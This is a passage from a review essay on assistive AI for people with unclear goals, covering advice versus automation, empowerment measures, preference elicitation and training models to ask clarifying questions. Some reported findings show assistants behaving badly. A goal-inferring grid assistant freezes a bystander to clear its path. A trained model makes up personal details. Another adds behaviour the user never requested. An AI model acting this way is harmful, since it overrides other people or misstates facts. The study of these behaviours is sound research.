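De Peuter and Kaski tested advice on 75 simulated travellers and compared it with four alternatives. In one, the traveller worked alone. In another, the assistant watched her plan alone for a while, inferred her goal and biases, and then built the whole trip. In the third, the assistant repeatedly asked her which of two trips she preferred before building one. In the fourth, the assistant acted by itself but handed individual decisions back to her when it was too unsure.

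Every choice or answer from the traveller counted as one interaction. From 18 interactions, advised travellers had significantly better trips than those using any of the alternatives. With fewer interactions, advice was at a disadvantage because the plan started empty and the traveller had to add every sight herself. A hybrid assistant that could both give advice and change the plan itself was ahead from eight interactions. Its lead came partly from bypassing travellers who had an anchoring bias. When De Peuter and Kaski removed that bias, advice alone led after nine interactions, and the ability to change the plan directly brought no significant benefit.

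The advising assistant had learned the travellers' goals only slightly better than the other assistants. De Peuter and Kaski attribute more of its lead to the fact that a bad suggestion usually leaves the plan as it was, while a bad automatic change spoils it. In the earlier booking example, a right booking scored 1 and a wrong one −2, so the assistant had to be more than two thirds sure before booking. If it only suggests the museum, and reading the suggestion takes 0.1 off the score, it needs to be only more than 10% sure, provided the traveller always judges suggestions correctly. Advice protects people only to the extent that they can recognise bad advice, so if she misjudges 12% of suggestions, whether good or bad, the threshold rises to about 30%.

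The other test was a stock-keeping problem, which De Peuter and Kaski compare to running a bakery. Each day for 50 days, a simulated manager decides how much to make of three products. Leftovers cost money to store, and customers who find the shelves empty may not come back. The managers knew how much they cared about storage costs and lost customers, but they planned with a single estimate of demand that could be too high or too low. The table gives the average reward over 20 runs.

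| | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Manager alone | 123.7 |
| Assistant acts, handing back single decisions | 163.1 |
| Assistant watches ten decisions, then takes over | 165.6 |
| Advice, with some direct action | 175.0 |
| Advice only | 185.5 |
| Full automation with the true goal | 187.6 |

Advice nearly matched an automatic system that knew the manager's goal from the start, but the manager still had to make all 50 decisions. When De Peuter and Kaski compared the methods at equal effort, the best option for a manager with very little time was to let the assistant run everything from the first day, based only on what managers typically want. The hybrid was best from 19 decisions until advice alone overtook it at 50.

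Both tests gave the assistant a user model of the right form, and De Peuter and Kaski acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the form is wrong. The simulated people also had fixed goals. De Peuter and colleagues recommend advice largely because designers develop their goals while they work, but these experiments only show that advice helps people who have a goal but cannot describe it.

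### Real designers under an optimiser

*Investigating Positive and Negative Qualities of Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Chan, Dudley and colleagues, 2022) shows how people feel when a computer takes over much of a design process. In the study, 40 novice designers worked on a virtual reality hand that can stretch beyond the user's real reach to touch distant objects. They had to make it fast and accurate by adjusting four settings, which controlled how the hand stretched and how the controller vibrated near a target.

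Half of the designers moved sliders and tested whatever they liked for up to an hour. The other half worked with Bayesian optimisation, a method that builds a statistical model of how the settings affect performance and uses it to choose the next design to test. The optimiser proposed 40 designs in a row, and the designer had to try each one on 36 targets. At the end, the designer chose three from the designs with the best trade-offs between speed and accuracy.

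The optimiser-led designs overshot their targets by 1.5 cm on average, compared with 2.2 cm for those made without the optimiser. The difference in speed was not significant. Designers who worked with the optimiser also reported less mental demand and less effort, although they spent 78 minutes on the task, compared with 52 for those who worked alone. Those who worked alone looked at far more designs, 271 on average, but these covered less of the range of possible settings. Six of them described getting stuck on small adjustments to an early idea.

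The designers led by the optimiser achieved better accuracy but felt much less control over the design and much less ownership of the result. They scored 23 for expressiveness, against 45 in the other group. One of them knew he wanted to reduce a particular setting but never received a design that did so. Another wished he could tell the system that he disliked a design. Two said the AI was responsible for the outcome. Even so, the two groups were about equally satisfied with their final designs and equally confident in them.

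Chan and colleagues conclude that this kind of optimisation suits novices when control is not critical. Their optimiser chose the next test and people could not refuse it, so the study shows the risk of taking decisions away but provides little evidence about how people respond to optional advice. The goal was also clear from the start, because the computer could measure speed and accuracy. Enjoyment is harder to measure, so a traveller would have more reason to object when the system ignores what she wants.

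*A Hybrid Intelligence Approach to Training Generative Design Assistants* (Mao, Rafner and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that generates office floor plans and lets an architect mark what she likes or dislikes in them. The tool asks for a reason, such as wanting the meeting room close to the open desks, and adds it to the goals for the next round of plans. The architect can change these goals when they conflict. Eight architectural professionals tried the tool, but there was no comparison group, so the trial cannot show whether their plans were better or whether they felt more in control than with an ordinary tool.

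### Is advice worth the attention?

Advice interrupts people and is slower than letting the assistant do the work. The bakery results support this objection, since automation did better when the manager could make only a few decisions. The simulations may also understate the burden of advice. They count adding a sight and comparing two complete trips as one interaction each, though a real traveller would find the comparison more tiring, and they leave out the effort of reading a suggestion that she then rejects.

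De Peuter and Kaski reply that people can consider a suggestion with little effort and dismiss a bad one quickly. Automation takes attention too, because somebody has to watch for mistakes. Which is the greater burden depends on how often the assistant makes mistakes and how hard they are to undo. A traveller with a free afternoon can glance at a few suggestions. But if she is about to board a plane and her hotel has just cancelled her booking, she may prefer an assistant that books a similar room and tells her afterwards.

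Assistants can also give advice less often. Chan and colleagues propose keeping the optimiser in the background while it learns from whatever the designer tests. It would make a suggestion only when she had spent a long time on settings she had already explored thoroughly, or when she pressed a button to ask for one. Such an assistant still has to guess what she wants before it can suggest anything useful.

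### Empowerment

An assistant can avoid that guess by giving the person more control over what happens next, whatever she decides to do with it. Researchers measure this control with a quantity called *empowerment*. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), were looking for a single measure that would tell any animal or robot which situations to prefer. They took a hint from the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players paid attention to mobility, the number of moves open to them. But a count of moves can mislead, because several moves may lead to the same result and a single move may have unpredictable results. They therefore defined empowerment as the most information that a person's or robot's actions can carry about what it will sense afterwards:

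𝓔 = max *I*(*A*; *S*′).

Here *A* is a sequence of actions and *S*′ is the state that follows. The mutual information, *I*, measures in bits how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing among the actions.

If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states a person can reach. A traveller who can walk to any of four sights this afternoon has 2 bits of empowerment. If the assistant gives her a metro pass that lets her reach eight sights, she has 3 bits. Each further doubling adds one bit.

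Places she might end up in by chance do not add to her empowerment. If a tour bus drops her at one of the eight sights at random, her empowerment is zero, because nothing she does affects where she goes. Partial control gives her some empowerment. If she can choose between two buses, but each goes to the other one's destination 10% of the time, she has about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit if the buses were reliable.

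*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) uses this measure to train assistants. In one illustration, a robot can open any of four doors for a person. One door is too small for her, and two of the others lead to the same place. Opening the small door doesn't increase her empowerment, and neither does opening a second door to the same place. The robot can work out which doors are worth opening without knowing where she wants to go.

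They then simulated a person who was walled in by heavy blocks on a grid and wanted to reach a particular square. An assistant could move the blocks but did not know which square was the goal. The table shows how often the person reached it in 100 trials and the average number of steps in the successful trials.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
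| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100%, 4.35 steps | 100%, 2.57 steps |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 92%, 4.51 steps | 55%, 3.30 steps |
| Infers the goal, with every square a candidate | 90%, 4.35 steps | 50%, 2.27 steps |
| Maximises the person's empowerment | 100%, 5.24 steps | 100%, 4.80 steps |
| Knows the goal | 100%, 4.10 steps | 100%, 1.91 steps |

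Goal inference was faster when the assistant had a short and correct list of goals. When the list was long or wrong, it sometimes pushed a block onto the square the person wanted to reach. She stood next to the block and waited, so the assistant learned nothing more about her goal and neither could make progress. The empowerment assistant had no list of goals to get wrong, but it was slower because it also cleared paths she did not need. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, since an assistant that switched to empowerment when the person got stuck would move the block away.

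Calculating empowerment exactly takes too long for most real tasks, so Du and colleagues also tried a shortcut. The program simulates random actions from the current state and measures how widely the results vary. They tested it with people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft that is hard to control. The assistant learned to steady the craft, which left the player free to steer, and players succeeded more often. The evidence comes from real users, but a steady craft helps wherever the player wants to land, and few kinds of help with a day in a city would suit every goal so well.

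### Counting only the options people use

A metro pass also gives access to car parks and depots, and ordinary empowerment counts each of them as much as a museum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaces ordinary empowerment with *effective empowerment*, which measures how much information a person's actions carry about later states when she behaves as she usually does, added up over time. Suppose a traveller is equally likely to visit any of four sights, and the pass adds four places that she never visits. Her empowerment rises from 2 bits to 3, but her effective empowerment stays at 2.

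This keeps the assistant from working on options that nobody wants. But if the traveller has never visited a food market because she has never heard of one, the assistant gets credit under this measure for making a market reachable only once she starts going. Effective empowerment therefore suits tacit goals, which already show in what people do, better than unformed ones.

Myers and colleagues also proved a link between empowerment and getting what one wants. Over a long enough time horizon,

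average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment),

where β again measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. Quadrupling effective empowerment thus doubles the guaranteed minimum. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach any state and that all possible goals are equally likely. Real travellers seldom want to spend the day in a depot. The guarantee also covers only the average over all goals, so a particular traveller could still be worse off.

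Their learning method trains a neural network to predict later states twice, once given the person's latest action and once without it. The difference between the predictions shows how much her action mattered, and the assistant is rewarded for making that difference large. They tested it in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, with a simulated partner that imitated human players. In the most cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with this assistant, 39 with one that inferred the partner's reward, 5 with one that used Du and colleagues' shortcut and 69 with one that moved at random. Since two of the methods did worse than random movement, the comparison mainly shows how hard the task was for older methods and is weaker evidence of how much the new one would help a person.

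In another kitchen, the assistant waited for the partner to put an onion into a pot and then added one to the same pot, even though filling another pot that was nearly full might have produced a dish sooner. Adding to the partner's pot gave her action more effect, which is what the training rewarded.

### Writing only what is predictable

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to language models that complete a programmer's code. These assistants often guess too far ahead. The programmer accepts a long block and then has to find and fix the part that rests on a wrong assumption. Asking her what she intends would interrupt her, so the researchers trained the assistant to write the predictable parts and stop where she has a real choice to make.

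The training needs only finished programs. The method picks a random point in a program, and a language model estimates how probable each piece of the text after it is. The method keeps the longest stretch from that point whose combined probability stays above a threshold, and the assistant learns to suggest that stretch. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60. The first three have a combined probability of 0.91, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.55, so the assistant learns to stop after three.

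Predictable typing adds little to the programmer's empowerment because it carries little information about how the program will turn out. If the assistant does that typing, the programmer's next action is more likely to matter. Ellis and colleagues describe their calculation as a rough approximation, and it gives only an upper limit on the empowerment of a single action.

The trained assistants were tested with a language model in place of the programmer. They raised the share of difficult coding problems solved by an average of 192% over assistants trained to continue the text for a fixed length. Ellis and colleagues then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each spent 15 minutes with the trained assistant and 15 minutes with an untrained version whose suggestions had a length limit. The trained assistant made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained one,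 and its suggestions were roughly half as long. People accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the untrained one's, and deleted less of the text they had accepted. Fourteen of the 18 preferred the trained assistant for use in practice.

People preferred the assistant that interrupted them less, which is relevant to the complaint that assistants take up too much attention. The result is weaker evidence for empowerment as a principle, because the human study cannot separate the benefit of stopping at a decision from the benefit of shorter suggestions. The simulations partly separate the two, since assistants limited to very short suggestions solved fewer problems even when the simulated programmer accepted those suggestions about as often. For the day trip, the same approach would mean filling in opening hours and walking routes while leaving the traveller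 to choose between a museum and the river.

### Too many options, and goals that close them off

Empowerment rises with the number of options, even from five hundred to a thousand, but a person has to look through them. If a traveller can already choose from 100 sights, a metro pass that opens up another 100 may make her day harder to plan. The measure is calculated as if she knew what each action leads to, and it does not count the effort of finding out.

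Advice partly solves the problem of having too many options to consider. De Peuter and colleagues point out that recommendations reduce a very large set of possible changes to a few worth considering. An assistant could keep many options open, for example by choosing a hotel near several metro lines, while showing the traveller only three plans at a time. It would then have to guess which three she would like to see, so it would still need to infer her goal, though to a lesser extent. The coding assistant avoids the problem differently, by removing routine decisions without adding new ones.

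Cases where people want to give up options are harder. Myers and colleagues give the example of a couple who can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. Similarly, if the traveller buys a ticket for the opera, she goes from eight possible evenings to one and loses 3 bits, although the opera may be why she came. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would favour leaving the evening free. It could stay out of the decision and help with everything else, but it would need something other than empowerment to identify the decision as hers to make.

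Keeping options open is most useful early in the day, while she is still deciding. By dinner time she needs a table more than a choice of eight restaurants that might have one. Having many options also doesn't ensure that her choice reflects her values. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) treats acting from distorted beliefs or inauthentic values as a form of disempowerment, and counting reachable states cannot reveal it.

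### When one person's options reduce another's

Suppose an assistant reserves a free, cancellable slot at every popular museum so that the traveller can decide in the morning. She has more options, but other visitors find the museums fully booked. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studied this kind of side effect on small grids with a user, an assistant and a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals, and boxes can block the way. The assistant learns to help the user and has no reason to consider the bystander.

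Yang and colleagues say that an assistant disempowers the bystander if it leaves her with less effective empowerment than an assistant that acts at random would. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four levels of ability, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table shows how often the bystander was disempowered.

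| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The problem therefore affects goal inference as well as empowerment. The two kinds of assistant did about equally badly when they could only move nearby boxes, and goal inference was much worse for the bystander when the assistant had more power. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as a disturbance that it could remove by freezing her. The empowerment assistant assumed that the bystander would wander about when it calculated the user's options, so it gained less by stopping her.

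The bystander lost control in other ways too. In one layout, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started walled into a corner, and the assistant left her there because the user never needed that corner.

These figures compare the assistant with a random one, which sometimes opens paths for the bystander by accident, so they do not show how she would have fared with no assistant. The simulated bystander also never changed her behaviour in response, whereas real people complain or book earlier next time. The grids do show that an assistant can reduce a stranger's control without being told to, and that more capable assistants need not do more harm if their objective is right.

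Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Among 106 layouts where the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, the joint version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached her own goals significantly less often. They weighted the two people equally, but note that there is no correct answer to how much each should count. The method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, and a traveller's assistant usually knows nothing about the other people who want to visit the museum that day.

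## Asking people what they want

An assistant that doesn't know what the traveller wants can infer her goal, give advice or keep her options open. It could also ask her. If she has been choosing museums because of the rain, watching her choose more won't reveal the reason, but she can give it in a sentence.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) give the example in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* of someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis. This person might follow professional tournaments or want to improve their own serve, and a more capable assistant would not necessarily guess better. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value of Information* that a request to book a flight to London leaves out the budget and the acceptable layovers, which even the most capable assistant could not work out from the request alone.

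Answering a question is also less trouble than dealing with a wrong result. The traveller needs a few seconds to say that she is vegan, but if the assistant finds out only after booking a steakhouse, she may miss lunch and lose her deposit. Her answer also records the goal in her own words, so she can reread and change it later, which she can't do if the assistant has only a probability inferred from her choices. But questions interrupt people and take effort to answer, and people sometimes answer them wrongly.

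### Comparisons, examples, open questions and edge cases

In a pairwise comparison, the assistant shows the traveller two plans and asks which she prefers. Comparisons suit tacit goals because she only has to recognise the better plan, but the assistant can't tell from her choice alone whether she picked it for, say, its museums or its late start. The assistant can also show her one example at a time and ask her to rate it or say yes or no.

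An open question, such as what would spoil the day, can bring up things the assistant never considered, like a bad knee, but the traveller has to put the answer into words herself. Questions about edge cases, such as whether she would still want to visit the Louvre if the queue took two hours, test where a preference stops. People rarely mention such limits until they face a case where they matter.

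Li and colleagues compared several of these forms, which they called *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE. They had GPT-4 spend five minutes inventing examples for people to judge, asking them yes-or-no questions or asking them open questions. Each of the 388 participants covered one of three topics: which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. They then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted their judgments from the conversation. Instead of answering questions, other participants wrote a short paragraph about what they wanted.

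GPT-4's predictions were better after questions than after written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, and in seven of ten when speed also counted. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than paragraphs on every topic, although the difference on stealing bread could have been chance. People also generally found answering yes-or-no questions or judging examples less demanding than writing.

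The email task shows why edge cases help. One participant wrote that addresses should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. On this task, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written paragraphs than with no information, and only the invented examples improved them significantly.

### From comparisons to a reward function

To learn a reward function from comparisons, an assistant can describe each plan by a list of features and give each feature a weight. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) uses a weighted sum of this kind for robots. For the day trip it might be

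R(plan) = *w*₁ × museum hours + *w*₂ × kilometres on foot + …

The usual rule for how people choose, the Bradley-Terry model, has the same form as De Peuter and Kaski's formula for accepting a suggestion:

P(prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)])).

Suppose plan A has three hours in museums and 6 km of walking, and plan B has one hour and 2 km. The assistant considers two types of traveller. Both value a museum hour at 1, but one loses 0.2 per kilometre walked and the other loses 1. If the traveller barely minds walking, plan A is ahead by 1.2, so she picks it 77% of the time. If she hates walking, plan A is behind by 2, so she picks it only 12% of the time. If the assistant starts at even odds and she picks A, its belief that she barely minds walking rises to 87%.

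Real goals have more features. Ten features with ten possible weights each give 10^10 combinations. Each comparison can at best halve the number that remain, so the assistant needs at least 34 comparisons to find the right combination, even with ideal pairs and perfect answers. The minimum rises to about 63 if the traveller answers correctly 90% of the time, and to about 280 if she does so 70% of the time, because each answer then provides only 0.12 bits of information. A fairly ordinary goal can therefore take the hundreds of questions that De Peuter and colleagues warned about. An assistant that only needs to plan a good day can stop much sooner, since many slightly different weights lead to the same plan.

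*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) notes that finding the ideal pairs is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every large case. In practice, it works well to choose one pair at a time, picking the one expected to reveal most about the weights. The person may have to wait while the computer works out the next pair, so *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) proposes choosing several at once, balancing the wait against the number of questions.

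The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that people comparing two plans respond to everything that matters in both. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) instead models which features a person will attend to in each comparison, and favours pairs of plans that differ in the features the robot still needs to learn about.

Comparisons also can't make up for a missing feature, such as whether food is vegan, unless the system can learn new features. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) had a neural network learn an additional feature from the same comparisons. Adding it predicted people's choices in a driving task better than using the hand-written features alone. For a missing dietary requirement, asking one open question would be much faster.

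### What a question is worth

Dong and colleagues calculate the value of a question as

value of acting after the answer − value of acting now − cost of asking,

where the first term is an average over the answers the person might give.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the traveller prefers museums and a 0.4 probability that she prefers landmarks. A right plan scores 10 and a wrong one scores −5, so planning for museums now has an expected score of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5 = 4. If the assistant asks first and the traveller always answers correctly, it makes the right plan every time and scores 10. The table shows what happens if she sometimes answers wrongly.

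| How often she answers correctly | Expected value after asking | Gain before the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 6 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 70% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 4 | 0 |

If her answers are right 70% of the time, an answer of "landmarks" lowers the assistant's estimate of the chance that she prefers museums to 39%, so the assistant changes the plan. If they are right 60% of the time, the same answer lowers it only to 50%. The assistant then has no reason to switch from museums whatever she says, so the question wastes her time. For the question to be useful in this example, her answers have to be more reliable than the assistant's own guess. An assistant that is already 90% sure gains nothing from answers that are right 80% of the time.

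People don't always give the same answer twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies and repeated the comparisons three days later. They chose the same reply again 73.9% of the time if they had first called it much better, but only 58.6% of the time if they had called it slightly better. If their preferences were fixed and their mistakes independent, they would have chosen the reply they actually preferred roughly 85% and 71% of the time, respectively. The sample is small, but the results suggest that questions about slight preferences are worth asking only when they take very little time or effort to answer.

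The formula also shows why an assistant shouldn't choose questions only by how much they reduce its uncertainty. If the wrong kind of sight were worth 9 to the traveller instead of −5, the assistant would be just as unsure, but a perfect answer would raise the expected value only from 9.6 to 10. Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probability of each possible goal, imagine the answers to several candidate questions, and ask one only if its value was positive. In 18 of 20 conditions across games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and shopping, this method matched or beat rules that keep asking until the model is confident enough, even though the researchers had tuned those rules for each task.

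*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested the same principle on household tasks with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk. Its assistant satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked roughly one-fifth as many questions as that model.

That method also accounts for whether the user could just correct the result. Suppose the assistant can show the traveller a draft plan that she can fix. If the effort of answering a question takes 1 off a plan worth 10, asking first is worth 9. Showing the museum draft is worth 10 if it is right. If it is wrong, which happens 40% of the time, it is worth 10 minus the effort of fixing it. So the draft is the better choice unless that effort is more than 2.5.

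Some questions are worth asking even when the assistant is sure of the goal. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) counts a change in the assistant's permissions as a possible benefit of an answer. Even if the assistant is certain that the traveller would enjoy the opera, it may still need to ask before spending €150 of her money. How much a question burdens the person also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that compete for one person's attention. An assistant can save that attention by looking for the missing information itself, and it can work on something else while it waits for a reply.

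### When the person has no answer yet

These calculations assume that a correct answer exists. A vegan traveller will answer a question about food correctly almost every time, so asking works very well for unstated goals. But if she is asked what she wants from the day and hasn't decided, her answer may reflect only which option came first or how the assistant worded the question. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people who must give a rating while unsure may give one that reflects no preference.

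Asking can then do harm. Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the traveller would come to prefer museums, but her answer now is a coin toss. An assistant that follows her answer will choose the right plan half the time, for an expected value of 2.5. Planning for museums without asking would have an expected value of 4.

Kreminski and Chung (2024) point out in *Intent Elicitation in Mixed-Initiative Co-Creativity* that a short request may come from someone who has left out part of a clear idea or from someone who doesn't have one yet. An assistant can't easily tell which. Their storytelling tool, Patchwork, presents open questions about the story, and a user who has no answer can have the AI suggest some. In informal tests, few users arrived with a detailed idea of the world they wanted to create. Patchwork also includes leading questions, such as why two characters don't get along when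 nobody has said they don't. These may help someone who is stuck, but they introduce new ideas rather than reveal what the person already wants.

When a traveller hasn't yet formed a goal, "I don't know" may be the most useful answer she can give, because it is a sign that the assistant should stop asking and show her something instead. She can't give that answer if the assistant accepts only "museums" or "landmarks".

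### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Companies usually train chatbots on people's preferences between replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this teaches models to guess what users want instead of asking. Raters rank possible next replies without seeing what happens afterwards, so a complete answer based on a guess looks more helpful than a question. In the museum example, a rater who judges only the next reply would score the guess 4 on average and the question 0, although the question could lead to a plan worth 10.

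According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers normally collect preferences only on single replies to the final prompt of a conversation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public dataset of such preferences, was collected the same way. Raters who write their own prompts and continue the conversation could judge an assistant's question by its results, but this is slower and more expensive.

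Li, Wu and Chang (2026) argue in *ClarEval* that coding benchmarks also reward guessing when they give a model a complete specification and one attempt, and count only whether the program works. ClarEval removes a goal or a requirement from programming tasks, or replaces a precise term with a vague one, and scores how quickly the model asks about what is missing.

### Training models to ask

The GATE experiments relied on instructions to GPT-4 and did not train it. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, trained a small model, Mistral 7B, to ask better questions. They used three language models:

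1. GPT-4 reads a description of an imaginary person and writes an ideal answer to that person's request, such as a job-interview guide for an astrophysicist.
2. Mistral sees only the request and asks questions. A third model plays the person and answers them. This is a *user simulator*.
3. After ten such conversations, the method keeps the one that makes the ideal answer most probable according to the original Mistral model.
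4. Mistral trains on the questions from the best conversations and on its own final answers, and the cycle repeats.

After two rounds, GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers above the original's on 72% of tasks. When other models played the person, the highest rates were 65% and 62%. The final answers in step 4 were essential to the training. A version trained only on questions lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Another version, trained on GPT-4's ideal answers, learned to make up personal details because those answers contained facts that nobody had mentioned in the conversation.

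Zhang and colleagues changed the preference labels instead. In their method, simulated users answer each clarifying question, see the model's next reply, and only then judge whether the question was better than a direct answer. Ties go to the direct answer, which discourages unnecessary questions. On ambiguous factual questions, this improved a combined measure of correct and complete answers by about 5% over ordinary labels. It also improved decisions about whether to ask by 3%.

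Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, extended this idea from one later reply to the rest of the conversation, and from questions to any kind of reply. Their method continues the conversation several times with a simulated user and sets

reward for a reply = average score of the conversations that follow from it.

Each conversation's score is its success at the task plus a language model's rating of how engaging it was, minus a penalty for length. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computing needed.

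One example is a request for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply supplied a program, but it converted everything to lower case and dropped common words, which the user had not asked for. Another reply asked about the user's requirements first. A language model that judged only the immediate reply rated the program higher. When the score included the simulated turns that followed, the question scored much better.

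Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B in this way. The table compares one version with the original model, and with the original model instructed to ask questions.

| | Overlap with the target document | Programs that passed their tests | Correct maths answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Original model, told to ask | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| CollabLLM | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% |

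CollabLLM's gains were modest in tests where a program played the user. Stronger evidence comes from a study in which 201 people wrote a blog post, story or personal statement with CollabLLM, the original model, or the original model told to ask questions. People who used CollabLLM were 17.6% more satisfied and took 10.4% less time than those who used the original model. Telling the original model to ask questions made people slower, partly because it asked unnecessary ones.

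CollabLLM also asks too many questions. On a separate test, it asked for clarification on 53% of ambiguous questions, up from 16% for the original model, but it failed to answer directly on 28% of the clear questions, up from about 10%. Some people in the writing study complained that they had to repeat information. One remedy is for assistants to remember earlier answers. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* tests whether coding assistants can use a person's past sessions to resolve a recurring ambiguity without asking again.

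### Scoring when to ask and when to stop

If a test counts only correct results, an assistant that asks five questions can score the same as one that asks a single good question. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores whole conversations. In its benchmark, RegretBench, a simulated user makes an ambiguous request with one of several possible meanings in mind. The assistant gets 1 point for finding the right meaning and loses points for unhelpful questions and for the amount of text it produces. Its *regret* is the difference between its score and a reference planner's. The planner has a list of the possible meanings and the questions that separate them.

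Ta and colleagues then divide regret by the amount the planner gains over answering immediately. A model that scores 0 does as well as the planner, and one that scores 1 does no better than answering immediately. The table shows results for four of the models they tested on factual questions.

| Model | Found the right meaning | Average turns | Score | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 1.4 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
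| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 1.2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 2.1 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2Think V2 | 74% | 4.1 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning about equally often, but Scout needed so much more conversation that it did little better than answering immediately. K2Think's score is so low mainly because it produced so much text. The penalty for text only roughly measures the user's effort, since one difficult question can be more tiring than three easy ones. On shopping requests, which are closer to planning a day trip, the best of three models had a normalised regret of 0.99.

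*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) has the assistant rank the possible tasks after every turn, so that researchers can see whether its questions are narrowing the list or merely prolonging the conversation.

Ta and colleagues also varied how the simulated users answered. Qwen 3.5 Flash found the right meaning 71% of the time with cooperative users, taking 1.1 turns on average, and 67% of the time with users who contradicted themselves, taking 2.3 turns. Llama 4 Maverick succeeded about 77% of the time with both groups, though it needed 2.5 turns with the contradictory users and 1.6 with the cooperative ones. But even the vague and contradictory users had a definite meaning in mind, so the benchmark does not test unformed goals.

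## Showing people options so that they can work out what they want

A traveller who hasn't decided what she wants from her day has no goal yet for an assistant to infer or ask about. Some researchers conclude that the assistant should give her something to react to, such as three quite different plans. She might notice that she keeps going back to the one with a long lunch by the river, and only then have a goal she could state.

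### Problems and solutions that develop together

Design researchers reached this view by watching designers at work, long before language models existed. *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation* (Schön, 1983) describes an architecture student, Petra, who is stuck because the school she is designing won't fit the slope. Her teacher, Quist, draws over her sketches. He sets her L-shaped classrooms down the hill in steps, finds that each step leaves a drop of about five feet, and sees that this would make nooks the height of a child. A gallery that Petra had treated as a passage becomes the main feature of the school. In *Reflective Conversation with Materials*, an interview with Bennett (1996), Schön said that there is no direct path from a designer's intention to the outcome.

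In *Creativity in the design process*, Dorst and Cross (2001) gave nine experienced industrial designers two and a half hours to design a litter system for Dutch trains, and recorded them thinking aloud. One designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor. He asked how the train toilets worked, was shocked to learn that they emptied onto the track, and made changing that a goal too. Judges gave his design the highest score for creativity.

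All nine designers learned that newspapers made up 40% of what was in the bins, and decided to collect newspapers separately. That changed the task, because a better bin was no longer enough. Dorst and Cross call this process *co-evolution*. A partial understanding of the problem suggests a partial solution, which changes how the designer sees the problem, and the designer goes back and forth between the two until they fit. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that co-evolution episodes also occur regularly in design teams, and that the team leader often starts them.

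In 1981, Linda Flower and John Hayes gave a similar account of writing. They argued that writers build a hierarchy of goals, from broad aims to small ones, and sometimes replace a major goal because of what they have learned by writing.

This research is good evidence that skilled people change their goals while they work. It is weaker evidence that assistants can help people work out what they want by showing them options, because the nine designers drew their own sketches, and people may learn more from drawing something than from looking at it.

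### Making several drafts before getting feedback

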